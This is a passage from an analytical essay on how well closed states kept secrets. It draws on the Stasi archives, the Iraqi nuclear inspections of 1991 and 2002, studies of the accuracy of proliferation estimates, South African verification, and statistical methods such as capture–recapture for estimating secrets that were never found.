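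Secrets that were successfully kept also enter the record more easily in the United States than in the former Soviet Union. Since 1951, American classification rules have been based on the assumption that officials will eventually declassify most documents, but Soviet rules were not. For much of the Cold War, an American official could usually mention a classified document in an unclassified one as long as he did not reveal the classified contents. In the Soviet Union, a classified document's existence was normally secret too, so later researchers would have had less idea what to look for.

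### The Stasi files

The archive of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, may allow the most complete audit of a closed state. East Germany became part of West Germany, its main rival, in 1990, and the people who then controlled the archive had little interest in protecting the old regime. Russia, by contrast, inherited the Soviet Union's security services and their reasons for keeping old secrets.

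Stasi officers began shredding their files in the autumn of 1989. When the machines failed, they tore up paper by hand. A later visitor heard of a hundred burnt-out shredders in one building at the Berlin headquarters. Protesters stopped most of the destruction by occupying the regional offices in December and the headquarters in January 1990. About 111 kilometres of files survived, along with some 16,000 sacks of torn paper, from which archivists have reassembled more than a million pages. A December 1991 law let people read their own files and gave researchers access to many others.

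The Stasi's counterintelligence officers kept records of Western spies they had caught, suspects they never charged and inquiries that came to nothing. Like the Soviet reports on lost papers, such files can reveal a suspected leak that neither side ever made public. They can also show that what a Western service thought was a leak was not one. Markus Wolf, who ran the Stasi's foreign intelligence branch, wrote in his memoirs that by the late 1980s every CIA agent in East Germany was working for his side. If he was right, a historian with access only to the CIA's files would mistake some material the Stasi had chosen to hand over for leaked secrets.

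Wolf's old branch is the largest gap in the archive. The reformers who took over in early 1990 let it dissolve itself, and it destroyed nearly all its files. But the CIA had obtained microfilm of its card indexes, and by 2003 it had returned copies of the German material to Germany. Historians can identify many of the branch's agents today only because those indexes leaked. The gap is less serious than it sounds for judging how well East Germany kept secrets, because the branch mainly stole other countries' secrets.

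The Stasi could not open files on spies it never suspected. Identifying them would require the files of the CIA and the West German intelligence service, which are still largely closed. East Germany also had fewer major secrets to lose than the Soviet Union. The nuclear weapons on its territory belonged to the Soviet army, which took its files home.

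## How outsiders' estimates fared when inspectors got in

Inspections allow a more direct check on outsiders' estimates than archives do, because inspectors can see what is in a closed state's buildings rather than what its officials wrote down. In Iraq under Saddam Hussein, inspectors in 1991 found a much larger nuclear weapons programme than foreign governments had suspected. In 2003 inspectors found no hidden arsenal, though several of those governments had expected one, partly because they had underestimated Iraq before.

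### The nuclear sites of 1991

When the American-led air campaign against Iraq began in January 1991, the planners had two nuclear sites on their target list. Inspectors eventually found more than twenty, according to a survey that the US Air Force commissioned after the war. American aircraft attacked a nuclear research centre at Atheer but spared another site, Furat, because the planners thought it was a general industrial plant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Nuclear Site Never Hit, U.S. Says* (1991).

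The United Nations made inspections a condition of the ceasefire. Iraq at first denied having a weapons programme, but a defector told the Americans about secret uranium plants. In June 1991 inspectors photographed a convoy of lorries carrying away large pieces of equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. The equipment came from calutrons, which enrich uranium electromagnetically.

A calutron sends electrically charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends their paths into curves. Uranium-235 atoms are slightly lighter than the rest, so they follow a curve about 0.6% tighter and land in a separate collector. The machines are slow and need huge magnets and a lot of electricity. The United States used them to enrich the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and gave them up soon after the war.

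Intelligence agencies had assumed they would spot a project as large and energy-intensive as Iraq's calutron program early on, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. They also thought nobody would choose such an outdated method, although the American government had declassified the details years earlier. Unlike the Soviet centrifuges, the calutrons used a great deal of electricity, but they still escaped notice, apparently because nobody was looking for them.

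Two of the inspectors, Davis and Kay, judged in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) that the calutron plant had put Iraq 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. They also reported European centrifuge technology and plans for an implosion device. They estimated that the programme had employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and cost $5 billion to $10 billion over ten years. If all 27,000 had known the secret for the whole ten years, Grimes's leak rate would imply a 67% chance of exposure. The true chance would have been lower, because many of them must have joined late or known little.

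Even with inspectors in the country, outsiders took years to learn how large the programme had been. A September 1991 press report, the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*, put the staff at 10,000 or more, well under half the figure Davis and Kay gave ten months later. The inspectors did not learn of a separate crash programme until 1995, when Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons industry, defected to Jordan. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* describes the crash programme's plan to make one or two bombs from highly enriched uranium that was under international safeguards.

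Inspectors also followed leads that came to nothing. According to a United Nations report, they visited eight newly designated sites on one mission. The documents they gathered at one site did not support rumours of an underground facility there, and they found no evidence of secret nuclear work at the others.

### The weapons of 2002

For some years American agencies believed that the war and the inspections had destroyed most of Iraq's banned weapons, and they had no hard evidence that any chemical or biological weapons remained. The Carnegie Endowment (2003), an American think tank, pointed out that their assessments became much more alarming in 2002, apparently without new evidence. Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, told Congress in July 2003 that the government had not acted on any dramatic discovery, and that the attacks of 11 September 2001 had made it see the old evidence differently.

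According to a later Carnegie Endowment study, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency admitted in September 2002 that it had no reliable information on whether Iraq was making or stockpiling chemical weapons. The next month, American intelligence agencies judged in a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They said they were seeing only part of Iraq's weapons effort, and cited the discoveries of the 1990s as proof of how much Iraq could hide. The military news service DVIDS reported that a Defense Intelligence Agency analyst told reporters Iraqi deception was a national effort to fool the entire world.

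President George W. Bush was unimpressed when CIA officials showed him the evidence that December. In *Trapped by a Mindset*, Tracey writes that Bush asked whether this was the best they had, and that George Tenet, the agency's director, called it a "slam dunk".

By then inspectors were back in Iraq. They carried out more than 700 inspections between November 2002 and March 2003 without finding a hidden arsenal, and the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, reported no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded anyway. Pollack (2004) recalls in *Spies, Lies, and Weapons* that much of the world expected the weapons to turn up once Saddam had fallen.

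David Kay, one of the inspectors who had uncovered the calutrons, first led the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion. The group had spent $300 million and employed many hundreds of people without finding any weapons of mass destruction, according to Brookings' *Stretching the Evidence*. It concluded in its final report in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. American soldiers later came across about 5,000 chemical shells and bombs, but Iraq had made them before 1991.

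Iraq had kept poor records of destroying its weapons, so inspectors in the 1990s could not reconcile its figures, and outsiders took the gap for a hidden stockpile. Saddam also wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons. By 2002 the secret was how little remained of the weapons programme Iraq had been hiding in 1990.

### When a lack of evidence counts as evidence

*Understanding Saddam*, in The National Interest, describes how many people before the 2003 war treated the lack of evidence as proof that Iraqi concealment worked. People who reason this way cannot distinguish a state with well-hidden weapons from one with none. This reasoning would have led to the right conclusion about Iraq's nuclear work in 1990, but it led to the wrong one in 2002.

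The rule does not account for how thoroughly anyone has searched. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors had checked only the materials and buildings that Iraq declared, so their failure to find calutrons elsewhere was little evidence that there were none. By March 2003, inspectors had gone into hundreds of buildings, including some that Western intelligence services had suggested. Their failure to find weapons there was real evidence of absence, though it could not rule out a small stock in a cellar.

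In *Looking Backward and Forward*, Wolf defends the original estimate. He argues that evidence can only make an outcome probable, so an estimate may have been sound even if the weapons never appear. He adds that Iraq might have destroyed them before the invasion or sent them abroad. Wolf is right that one bad outcome does not discredit a probability, but the agencies had stated as fact that the weapons existed, with very little recent evidence. The Survey Group's documents and interviews also indicated that Iraq destroyed the weapons in 1991, eleven years before the estimate.

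Analysts had a reason to lean towards the worst case. According to the CIA's *Watching the Bear*, they thought during the Cold War that an underestimate could lead to defeat, while an overestimate would only lead to more military preparation than necessary. But the overestimate of Iraq's weapons programmes helped to start the 2003 war.

### Overcorrecting

The political scientist Cullen Nutt argues that an intelligence agency will accept weaker evidence of a weapons programme if its last big failure was missing one, and will demand stronger evidence if that failure was a false alarm. Bakich (2019), in *Article Review 119*, describes how Nutt tested this on Libya and Syria.

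Israeli intelligence knew nothing of Libya's nuclear programme until Libya agreed to give it up in December 2003. After missing this, the Israelis watched Syria closely and were quick to suspect a reactor there. The CIA had similar information and was monitoring the building site at Al Kibar in eastern Syria, but it had just been wrong about Iraq. It continued to believe that Syria had no nuclear ambitions until 2007, when the Israelis produced photographs from inside the building that showed Syrian and North Korean scientists at a reactor. Even then, American officials said they had only "low confidence" that Syria had a weapons programme.

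Bakich finds Nutt's theory plausible but incomplete. By its logic, American agencies should have been quick to see links between Iraq and al-Qaeda after missing the plot of 11 September 2001. But they remained sceptical, and political and defence officials made the claim instead. Two agencies and two target countries are also a small sample. Still, the Syrian case shows that analysts can watch a site for years, with much the same information as a more suspicious ally, and not draw the right conclusion.

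Anyone who tries to correct for missing secrets faces this danger. A reader who has just learned about the calutrons is in much the same position as the analysts of 2002, who also knew that Iraq had once hidden a great deal.

### Which mistake is more common

Iraq provides one large underestimate and one large overestimate. Researchers who have counted many cases disagree about which is typical.

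Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount compared American estimates with what is now known about 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to build nuclear weapons. An early version of their work, *Misunderestimation* (2006), concluded that the United States had overestimated programmes much more often than it had underestimated them or got them right. They published a revised version in 2014. *Weapons grade*, Koch's 2010 profile of Montgomery, counts nine overestimates out of 16. Montgomery mainly blamed politics, citing as an example estimates of North Korea, which had grown more ominous as relations with Washington got worse.

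Alex Bollfrass reached almost the opposite conclusion, which he summarised at Good Authority in 2018. He compared Cold War estimates by American, British, East German and West German intelligence with what historians now believe. The American and British estimates were right well over 90% of the time, while the German services were wrong about half the time. Since the 1960s, underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates. He regards the 2002 Iraq estimate as a major exception.

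*Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller 2021) examines American analysts' judgments about what other countries intended to do, taken from seven estimates written between 1957 and 1966. Miller set aside about a fifth of the judgments as too vague to test. He counted a judgment as right if the analysts gave an event better than even odds and it happened within the period they named, or if they gave it less than even odds and it did not.

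| Study | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Misunderestimation* | American estimates of 16 states' progress, judged state by state | Overestimates in nine states |
| Bollfrass, at Good Authority | Cold War estimates by four countries' services, judged one by one | American and British estimates over 90% right; since the 1960s, ten underestimates for each overestimate |
| Miller | 199 American judgments of other countries' intentions, 1957–66 | About 78% right |

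These results conflict less than they seem to, because Montgomery and Mount counted states while Bollfrass counted estimates. In a count of states, one that American analysts badly overestimated once may count against them even if they were right about it in most years. In a count of estimates, an agency can collect many correct ones by repeating that a country with no interest in nuclear weapons is not building any.

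The balance of American analysts' errors shifted towards underestimates around the start of the period covered by Bollfrass's tenfold figure. The percentages in Miller's *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* imply that analysts raised 18 false alarms and missed 4 real cases in 1957 and 1958, then raised 8 false alarms and missed 13 real cases from 1960 to 1966.

Accuracy improved too, from 49% in the 1950s estimates to 87% in the 1960s ones. Answering "no" every time would have scored 58% and 64% respectively, so the early analysts did worse than that and the later ones did much better. Miller thinks they learned from their early failures. He also found that 89% of the judgments in a 1974 estimate were right.

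Bollfrass also found that foreign agencies judged larger and more complex nuclear programmes less accurately, which complicates the view that large secrets get out. The Soviet programme fits this finding, since American analysts located its main plants but misjudged their output.

### Programmes that may never enter the count

Researchers can't tell whether an estimate was right unless they know what the country was really doing. Suppose analysts judge that 20 countries have no weapons programme, but three have secretly started one. One programme becomes public, and the other two governments abandon theirs and never mention it. The analysts will appear to have been right about 19 of the 20 countries (95%), when they were right about 17 (85%).

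Undiscovered programmes can also make good estimates look like false alarms. In 2010 Montgomery counted North Korea among the countries that the United States had overestimated, and he doubted that it had a developed uranium enrichment programme. That November, North Korean officials showed visiting American scientists a hall and told them it contained 2,000 centrifuges. The discovery made the American suspicions look much more plausible than they had a few months before, though it did not prove every earlier warning right.

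The record of estimates is also incomplete. In the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*, Bollfrass describes a British list of intelligence reports with several titles blacked out. He suspects that most of these concern Israel, which still does not admit to having made nuclear weapons. The Americans discovered Israel's reactor complex at Dimona at the end of 1960, at least two years after construction began, and West German intelligence still had no proof in 1985 that Israel had working weapons.

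Moeed Yusuf's 2009 Brookings history of nuclear forecasts found that every country that eventually built nuclear weapons had been on the lists of suspects, although analysts often got the date wrong. The Soviet Union tested a bomb earlier than the Americans had first predicted, and India later. This is only partly reassuring, because the finding covers countries that succeeded, most of which revealed their success by testing a bomb, and leaves out any government that tried and gave up before anyone noticed.

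### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa nearly kept its nuclear weapons secret, and nobody could have counted the case if it had. It built six weapons during the 1980s, began dismantling them in July 1990 and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty a year later as a country without nuclear weapons. President F. W. de Klerk did not disclose that the weapons had existed until March 1993.

Outsiders already had strong suspicions about South Africa. In 1977 a Soviet satellite had photographed a site in the Kalahari desert that looked ready for a nuclear test, and the Soviets told the Americans. Without de Klerk's announcement, South Africa would probably still have appeared in studies as a suspect, but researchers might not have known whether it had finished any weapons, or how many. An analyst who said in 1989 that it had several bombs would have been right but unable to prove it. A country that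 had never prepared a test site might not have appeared in the studies.

The announcement also let inspectors check whether South Africa had built more than the six bombs it admitted to. The National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) describes how they did it. South Africa gave the IAEA a history of the programme, a list of the people involved and the production records of its enrichment plant. The inspectors recalculated the plant's daily output and compared the uranium that went in with the uranium that came out.

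The National Academies give an example for a typical plant. A tonne of natural uranium contains about 7.1 kilograms of uranium-235. If the plant turns it into 4 kilograms of bomb material that is 90% uranium-235, that material contains 3.6 kilograms of the isotope. The other 3.5 kilograms stay in the depleted uranium, at a concentration of 0.35%. If the operators wrongly recorded 0.30%, half a kilogram would seem to be missing. Over the 370 tonnes of depleted uranium South Africa had stored, an error of that size would come to 185 kilograms, enough for about three of its bombs.

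When inspectors sampled South Africa's depleted uranium, they found substantially more uranium-235 than the accounts showed, which helped to explain why less of it had become bomb material. The remaining uncertainty was less than 25 kilograms, about 5% of the declared stock, and the inspectors concluded that they had no evidence of hidden weapons.

South Africa and Iraq both got rid of weapons in secret. South Africa had kept production records that inspectors could test, and they largely believed its account. Many governments did not believe Iraq, which could not document what it had destroyed.

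This method would be much less reassuring for a larger arsenal. The American reactors at Hanford made 76.4 tonnes of plutonium. Even if inspectors could estimate the total to within 2%, about 1.5 tonnes would remain uncertain, enough for nearly 200 bombs at 8 kilograms each. Inspectors also couldn't expect to find hidden weapons by searching, because a building the size of a house can hold hundreds and their radiation is hard to detect from more than about 100 metres away. The National Academies think the surest way to find such a store is for someone who knows about it to talk.

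### The record of inspections under treaties

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how well countries have checked compliance with three kinds of nuclear agreement: treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, arms limits between the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia), and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest widely used verification system for each kind of agreement has no known major failure. Each system faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating, such as the development of a banned missile, and detected them all.

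The older IAEA system did much worse. Its designers had concentrated on the sites that governments declared, so it repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Baker notes that outsiders discovered the weapons programmes involved, or the governments abandoned them, before any produced a weapon. Iraq came close enough to a weapon that governments gave the inspectors much stronger powers.

Baker refers to "known" failures, and his record would not include a violation that stayed secret. The number of known attempts is also too small to justify much confidence. If a system had only a 50% chance of catching each cheat, it would still catch three out of three one time in eight. Bollfrass's comparison is better evidence that inspections help, because it found that foreign agencies tended to judge programmes more accurately when the IAEA inspected them more strictly. He thinks even inspectors who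 only check the accounts at open sites make secret work harder to hide.

### Whether hiding is getting easier

All of these studies cover past cases, and new technology could change how well states can keep secrets. Allison and Herzog (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that AI could replace some of the specialists a bomb programme needs, and that 3D printing could let a country make parts it would otherwise have to import. But outsiders can get daily satellite pictures of almost anywhere and use AI to search them and to look for suspicious patterns in trade.

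Allison and Herzog represent this race with a simple index. Let *P* stand for a government's ability to hide a nuclear programme and *D* for outsiders' ability to detect one. Then

relative advantage = *P* − *D*.

They start *P* at 20 and *D* at 50, so the index begins at −30, which favours the detectors. They assume *P* rises along a smooth S-shaped curve, because companies keep improving AI for commercial reasons. *D* rises in occasional jumps, because governments have tended to improve detection only after a crisis, as they did after finding Iraq's programme in 1991. In their faster scenarios, hiding overtakes detection between jumps.

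The index is a way to organise the argument, as they acknowledge, and its results depend heavily on the assumed speeds of *P* and *D*, which nobody has measured. For example, if *P* gains 5 points a year and *D* gains 10 points only once in a decade, the index reaches +10 after ten years and hiding has the advantage. If *D* instead gains 10 points every two years, the index is still at −30.

Allison and Herzog also report Montgomery's counter-argument that governments may struggle to fit new technology into their nuclear programmes, as many did with earlier equipment. They reply that AI is already so widely used commercially that most governments will have people who know how to use it. But even with AI, a government still needs a plant to enrich uranium or make plutonium.

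It is less clear how much information outsiders would lose if 3D printing replaced imported parts. The CIA and Britain's MI6 found Libya's nuclear programme through its foreign suppliers, and in October 2003 they arranged the seizure of a ship carrying centrifuges to Tripoli. But Bollfrass found that intelligence agencies were generally less accurate about programmes that relied on imports. They underestimated Pakistan's progress even though British and American intelligence had been watching its chief nuclear importer, A. Q. Khan, since early in his career.

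## Whether statistics can recover the secrets nobody found

Archives and inspections have added many cases to the record, but historians cannot add a secret that nobody has found. Statisticians often estimate things they can't count in full, such as the fish in a lake or the deaths in a war, and two of their methods might work on Soviet secrets. One estimates the leak hazard from how long each secret lasted, and the other estimates the number of undiscovered secrets from the overlap between incomplete lists of known ones.

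### Estimating the leak hazard from lifetimes

Suppose a state starts 100 secret programmes, each with a 2% chance of leaking per year, and historians can follow all of them for 20 years. About 33 will leak, after 9.3 years on average. Statisticians call the other 67 cases "censored", because historians know only that they stayed secret for at least 20 years.

Someone who knows only about the 33 leaked secrets might conclude that secrets last 9.3 years on average and therefore leak at a rate of 1/9.3, or 10.7%, a year. This is more than five times the true rate. The 33 cannot include a secret that would leak in its fortieth year, so their average lifetime would be under 20 years no matter how well the state kept its secrets.

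The remedy is to count the years in which nothing happened:

leak hazard = number of leaks / total years in which the secrets could have leaked.

The 33 leaked secrets contribute about 307 years and the 67 others contribute 1,340. Dividing 33 by 1,647 gives 2.0%, the true rate.

Most of those years come from the secrets that held, which are the hardest to find. If historians could list only 33 of the 67, the same calculation would give 3.4%, and if they could list only seven, 7.4%. Historians need a list drawn up without regard to what leaked. Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset* comes close to this for one kind of secret. It covers 253 nuclear plants, records when they were built and operated, and marks those that governments may have built in secret. Historians would also need to know when a foreign service first learned of each plant. Even then, no such list can include a plant that is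 still unknown.

Researchers can sometimes use serial numbers to estimate how many secret documents existed in total. During the Second World War, Allied statisticians estimated German tank production from the numbers stamped on captured tanks. *Estimating the size of a hidden finite set* (2018) includes this problem among its ways of counting hidden groups. If a Soviet office numbered its secret orders from 1, and five turned up with 240 as the highest number, the usual estimate of the total would be 240 + 240/5 − 1, or 287. This assumes that the office skipped no numbers and that the orders survived at random. The estimate also covers all the orders, including many that no foreign service would have wanted.

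The lifetimes method also requires historians to know when a secret leaked, and at Kyshtym the public date was off by more than eighteen years. It further assumes that secrets drop out of observation for reasons unrelated to their risk of leaking. If the KGB closed programmes when it suspected a spy, the riskiest ones would disappear from the data just before they leaked, and the estimated risk would be too low.

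The simple formula also assumes a constant hazard. With enough cases, historians can drop that assumption by estimating the rate for each year separately. For example, they can divide the number of leaks in a programme's fifth year by the number of secrets still kept when that year began. But this leaves few leaks in each year, and even a single overall rate is imprecise when there are few leaks. Five leaks in 250 years of exposure also give 2% a year, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.65% to 4.7%. Over 20 years, that range implies a 12% to 61% chance of a leak.

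### Kaplan's terror plots

In *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States* (2012), Edward Kaplan, a management scientist at Yale, used the lifetimes method to estimate how many Islamist plots were in progress at any one time. He searched records of terrorism prosecutions and an earlier list of plots, and found 35 plots with specific plans to attack Americans. Seven had ended in an attack or an attempt, and 28 in arrests.

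Kaplan knew when each plot ended but not exactly when it began, so he used court papers to set an earliest and a latest possible start. For the plot to attack the Fort Dix army base in New Jersey, these were 3 January 2006, when the plotters practised shooting, and 11 August, when one of them scouted the base. Kaplan assumed the plot was equally likely to have begun on any day between those dates. He could do this for 30 of the 35 plots.

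He also had to allow for the limits of his study. A plot entered it only if it ended between 11 September 2001 and 30 June 2011, so long plots that began late were likely to be missing. Let *S*(*x*) be the chance that a plot lasts longer than *x* days. For a plot with earliest start *e*, latest start *l* and end date *c*, he calculated

likelihood = [*S*(*c* − *l*) − *S*(*c* − *e*)] / [(*l* − *e*) × *Q*],

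where *Q* is the chance that a plot with those possible start dates would end during the study period. He then looked for the curve *S* that made the 30 observed plots most likely. The average plot lasted 270 days, and he estimated that 95% of plots lasted between 33 and 750 days.

A constant hazard fitted the plots badly. A two-stage model, in which the plotters first choose a target and then arrange the attack, fitted much better. In that model, a plot is very unlikely to end in its first days and becomes more likely to end as it goes on. The hazard for state secrets might instead fall over time, as Ross suggests, but the results for plots are a reason not to assume that it is constant.

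Kaplan estimated the number of plots in progress by multiplying how often they began by how long they lasted. Thirty plots began in 9.8 years, or 3.06 a year, and they lasted an average of 270 days, or 0.74 years. An average of 3.06 × 0.74 = 2.26 plots were therefore under way at any time, with a 95% interval from 1.42 to 3.6. Adding the five plots without start dates raised the average to 2.64.

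Kaplan's estimate is careful, but it does not count undetected plots. An FBI informant was in the car when the Fort Dix plotter scouted the base, nine months before the arrests, so the authorities already knew about at least one of the plots "in progress". Kaplan also leaves out plots that fizzled out on their own. If one such plot had gone unnoticed for every plot in the study, and these had lasted as long on average, the true number in progress would have been twice his figure, and his data would have looked the same. His method corrects for plots that have not ended yet. Applied to state secrets, it would correct for those that will leak later but not for those that never will.

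In an earlier paper, *Terror Queues*, Kaplan tried to estimate the number of undetected plots from how busy undercover agents were. He treated plots as customers and agents as the staff who serve them. An agent is either free to look for new plots or busy stopping one already found. Suppose each free agent has a 1% chance per month of finding any particular plot. If 50 free agents find two plots a month, about four must be hidden at any time, because 50 × 4 × 1% = 2. To use this method on the Cold War, a historian would need to know how likely a CIA officer was to find a given Soviet secret, which is nearly what the historian is trying to estimate.

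### Estimating the total from two lists

Biologists use capture–recapture to count animals they cannot see all at once. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and see how many are marked. The National Academies' *General Approaches to Capture-Recapture Sampling* traces the method back at least to the nineteenth century.

For secrets, the two catches could be what a foreign service learned from human sources and what it learned from technical collection. Suppose human sources found 30 secrets, technical collection found 40, and 12 are on both lists. Technical collection therefore found 12 of the 30 secrets that human sources knew about, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the secrets, and it found 40, there must have been 100:

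total = 30 × 40 / 12 = 100.

The service has seen 30 + 40 − 12 = 58 of the secrets, so 42 are unseen. The calculation is attractive here because it doesn't require a list of the secrets that held.

The method needs the two lists to be independent, meaning that a secret on one list is no more likely than any other secret to be on the second. This is unlikely for spies and satellites, because both can more easily find a programme with a huge plant and thousands of workers. In the next example, human sources find 50% of the large programmes, technical collection finds 70% of them, and each finds 10% of the small ones.

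| Programmes | True number | Found by human sources | Found by technical collection | Found by both, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 50 | 25 | 35 | 17.5 |
| Small | 50 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| All | 100 | 30 | 40 | 18 |

The two lists still contain 30 and 40 secrets, but the overlap has grown from 12 to 18, so the estimated total falls to 30 × 40 / 18, or about 67. The service has seen 52 secrets and would think that only about 15 remained, when the true number is 48. Sorting the programmes by size and estimating each group separately would fix this example, but historians can't sort programmes by a quality they haven't recorded.

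The two channels also influence each other. When a defector describes a factory, analysts can point satellites at it, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If a service instead saves its spies for places that satellites can't see into, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high. Poor matching also makes the estimate too high. Soviet plants went by several names, and a historian who missed three of the original 12 matches would get a total of 133.

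Capture–recapture can't detect secrets that neither channel could have reached. If the state had another 100 such secrets, the lists and their overlap would be the same, so the estimate would still be 100, half the true total. If only four men knew the real figure for Soviet defence spending, it may have been nearly such a secret, because there was no building to photograph and almost nobody to recruit.

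Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016), in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*, explain why cases that are nearly impossible to detect make the total hard to estimate. A discovered secret that had a 50% chance of reaching any list stands for two secrets, itself and one like it that nobody found, while one that had a 1% chance stands for 100. Finding or missing a single secret of the second kind can therefore change the estimated total by 100, and very different numbers of hidden cases can fit the same data equally well. They recommend estimating only how many cases had more than some minimum chance of detection. This more modest estimate would exclude most of the secrets that people argue about.

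### Why more lists do not settle it

Researchers with three or more lists can allow for some dependence between the lists. They still have to assume something about the cases on no list, and they cannot test that assumption because they have no data on those cases. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) shows how much the estimate depends on it.

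Researchers reanalyzed four lists of civilians killed in the Kosovo war between March and June 1999, which together recorded 4,400 deaths. They estimated 9,691 deaths by assuming that two of the lists, one from the American Bar Association and one from Human Rights Watch, were independent of each other. When they instead used the original analysis's assumption, which allows every pair of lists to be dependent but rules out the most complicated pattern involving all four, the estimate rose 75% to 16,941.

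Aleshin-Guendel and his colleagues prefer the lower figure because they can defend its assumption. The two organisations interviewed refugees in similar areas, and neither tried to include or avoid people who had spoken to another project. The assumption behind the higher figure is very hard to judge because it has no such plain meaning. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) makes an assumption of the same kind to estimate deaths in Gaza.

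They also tested their own preferred assumption. Human Rights Watch had chosen some areas because of reports of abuses, so a death on its list may have been more likely to appear on the Bar Association's list too. If deaths that Human Rights Watch missed had 30% lower odds of being on the Bar Association's list, the estimate would rise from 9,691 to 12,942. They advise researchers who cannot justify any assumption not to publish an estimate.

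### Spies and stolen uranium

Nobody seems to have published a capture–recapture estimate of spies or of leaked state secrets. Researchers have counted known cases instead. Taylor and Snow (2010) built a database of 139 Americans charged with spying against their own government and noted that it left out undetected traitors.

Riehle's list of 62 Soviet illegals looks more promising, because he drew it largely from two sources, Mitrokhin's notes on KGB files and the files of American and Canadian counterintelligence. But GRU illegals had almost no chance of appearing in Mitrokhin's notes, and the two sources are not independent. For example, Albert Dittrich, an East German, lived in the United States from 1978 under the name of a dead American boy. The FBI found him in the 1990s because of Mitrokhin's notes.

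Researchers may not be able to tell which list a spy belongs on. The MGB, the KGB's predecessor, sent Shota Tkeshelashvili and Izabella Stepanyan to Iran in 1952 to pose as refugees, and the CIA later hired them both. Riehle could not establish whether American counterintelligence ever learned who they were. Measuring the overlap between the lists would depend on files that are still closed.

Stanev and Fetter (2017), in *Estimating the Amount of Nuclear Weapon-usable Material Outside Government Control*, applied capture–recapture to a secret trade with very few known cases. Police and border guards made 21 publicly documented seizures of plutonium or highly enriched uranium between 1992 and 2015, totaling about 20 kilograms. Seized material is not put back on the black market, where it could be caught again, so Stanev and Fetter counted two seizures from the same original source as a recapture.

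The estimate is based on the assumption that one pair of the 21 seizures came from the same place. The formula then gives a total of about 105 smuggled items, with a standard deviation of about 70. If no two seizures came from the same place, the same formula gives an infinite total, so the result depends almost entirely on that assumption.

Stanev and Fetter worried that the largest shipments were missing from the data. The heaviest seizure was under 5 kilograms, so they used a method that Alan Turing and Irving Good developed for estimating the chance of seeing something new. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. With the seizures sorted by weight in one-kilogram steps, the method gave a chance of about 9.5% that the next shipment would be heavier than any so far. Allowing for this chance more than doubled the estimated average weight and raised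 their best estimate of the missing material from 80 to 180 kilograms. Adding a single disputed case from 1998 raised it to 230 kilograms.

They call their own assumptions "highly questionable", which is fair given so few seizures. Large Soviet programmes are about as scarce as the seizures. The lesson about size also applies, since undiscovered secrets may differ from the known ones in importance as well as number.

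### Bounds and breaking points

Historians who cannot justify an assumption about the missing secrets can still calculate the range of possible leak rates. Suppose they know from serial numbers that a state had 100 secrets, and the record contains 25 that leaked and 20 that held. The other 55 may have leaked or held. If all of them held, the leak rate was 25%, and if all of them leaked, it was 80%. This range is too wide to settle an argument, but it must contain the true rate if the serial numbers are right. The modest assumption that at least half of the 55 held lowers the maximum to about 53%.

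A single long-lived secret can also rule out high leak rates, even though historians selected it for its long life. The whaling figures stayed secret for 45 years. If a secret had a 20% chance of leaking each year, its chance of lasting that long would be about one in 23,000. Even if the Soviet Union had 1,000 similar secrets, we would expect only 0.04 of them to last 45 years. The annual leak rate for falsified statistics that few outsiders were checking must therefore have been well below 20%.

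Low leak rates are harder to rule out, because any number of known leaks fits a low rate if there were enough secrets. But the size of a state's workforce limits how many large programmes it could have hidden. The Soviet Union could not have had 1,000 hidden programmes the size of Biopreparat, because together they would have employed 50 million people, a large part of its workforce. There is no such limit for secrets that needed only a dozen scientists.

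An unsuccessful search can also provide an upper limit. In 1965 and 1966 the FBI started three programmes to find illegals, by searching immigration records, tracing payments from Swiss banks and checking European immigrants who had entered the United States through Canada. Riehle writes that none had identified a single illegal by 1970, and suggests that there may not have been many left to find. But if each illegal had a 30% chance of turning up in at least one search, there would still have been about a 6% chance that eight illegals all escaped. On that assumption, the FBI could reasonably have ruled out 20 illegals but not five.

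For capture–recapture, the useful test is how strongly the two lists would have to depend on each other to change the conclusion. In the example with 30, 40 and 12 secrets, the number unseen is

unseen = 42 × *r*,

where *r* compares the odds that human sources found a secret when technical collection had also found it with the odds when it had not. If the lists are independent, *r* is 1. If the odds were twice as high for secrets that technical collection had found, 84 secrets are unseen, and if they were five times as high, 210 are. A reader who doubts that the lists were independent can choose his own *r* and see whether the argument survives.

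The same can be done for a leak rate by asking how many undiscovered secrets would overturn it. Suppose ten known programmes all leaked after a total of 100 years of exposure, a rate of 10% a year. A true rate of 2% would require another 400 years without a leak, such as 20 unknown programmes that each lasted 20 years. Someone who thinks the Soviet Union had 20 such programmes should reject the 10% figure. It seems unlikely that 20 programmes as large as Biopreparat could have stayed completely hidden for more than thirty years after the Soviet collapse, but quite possible that 20 small laboratories did.

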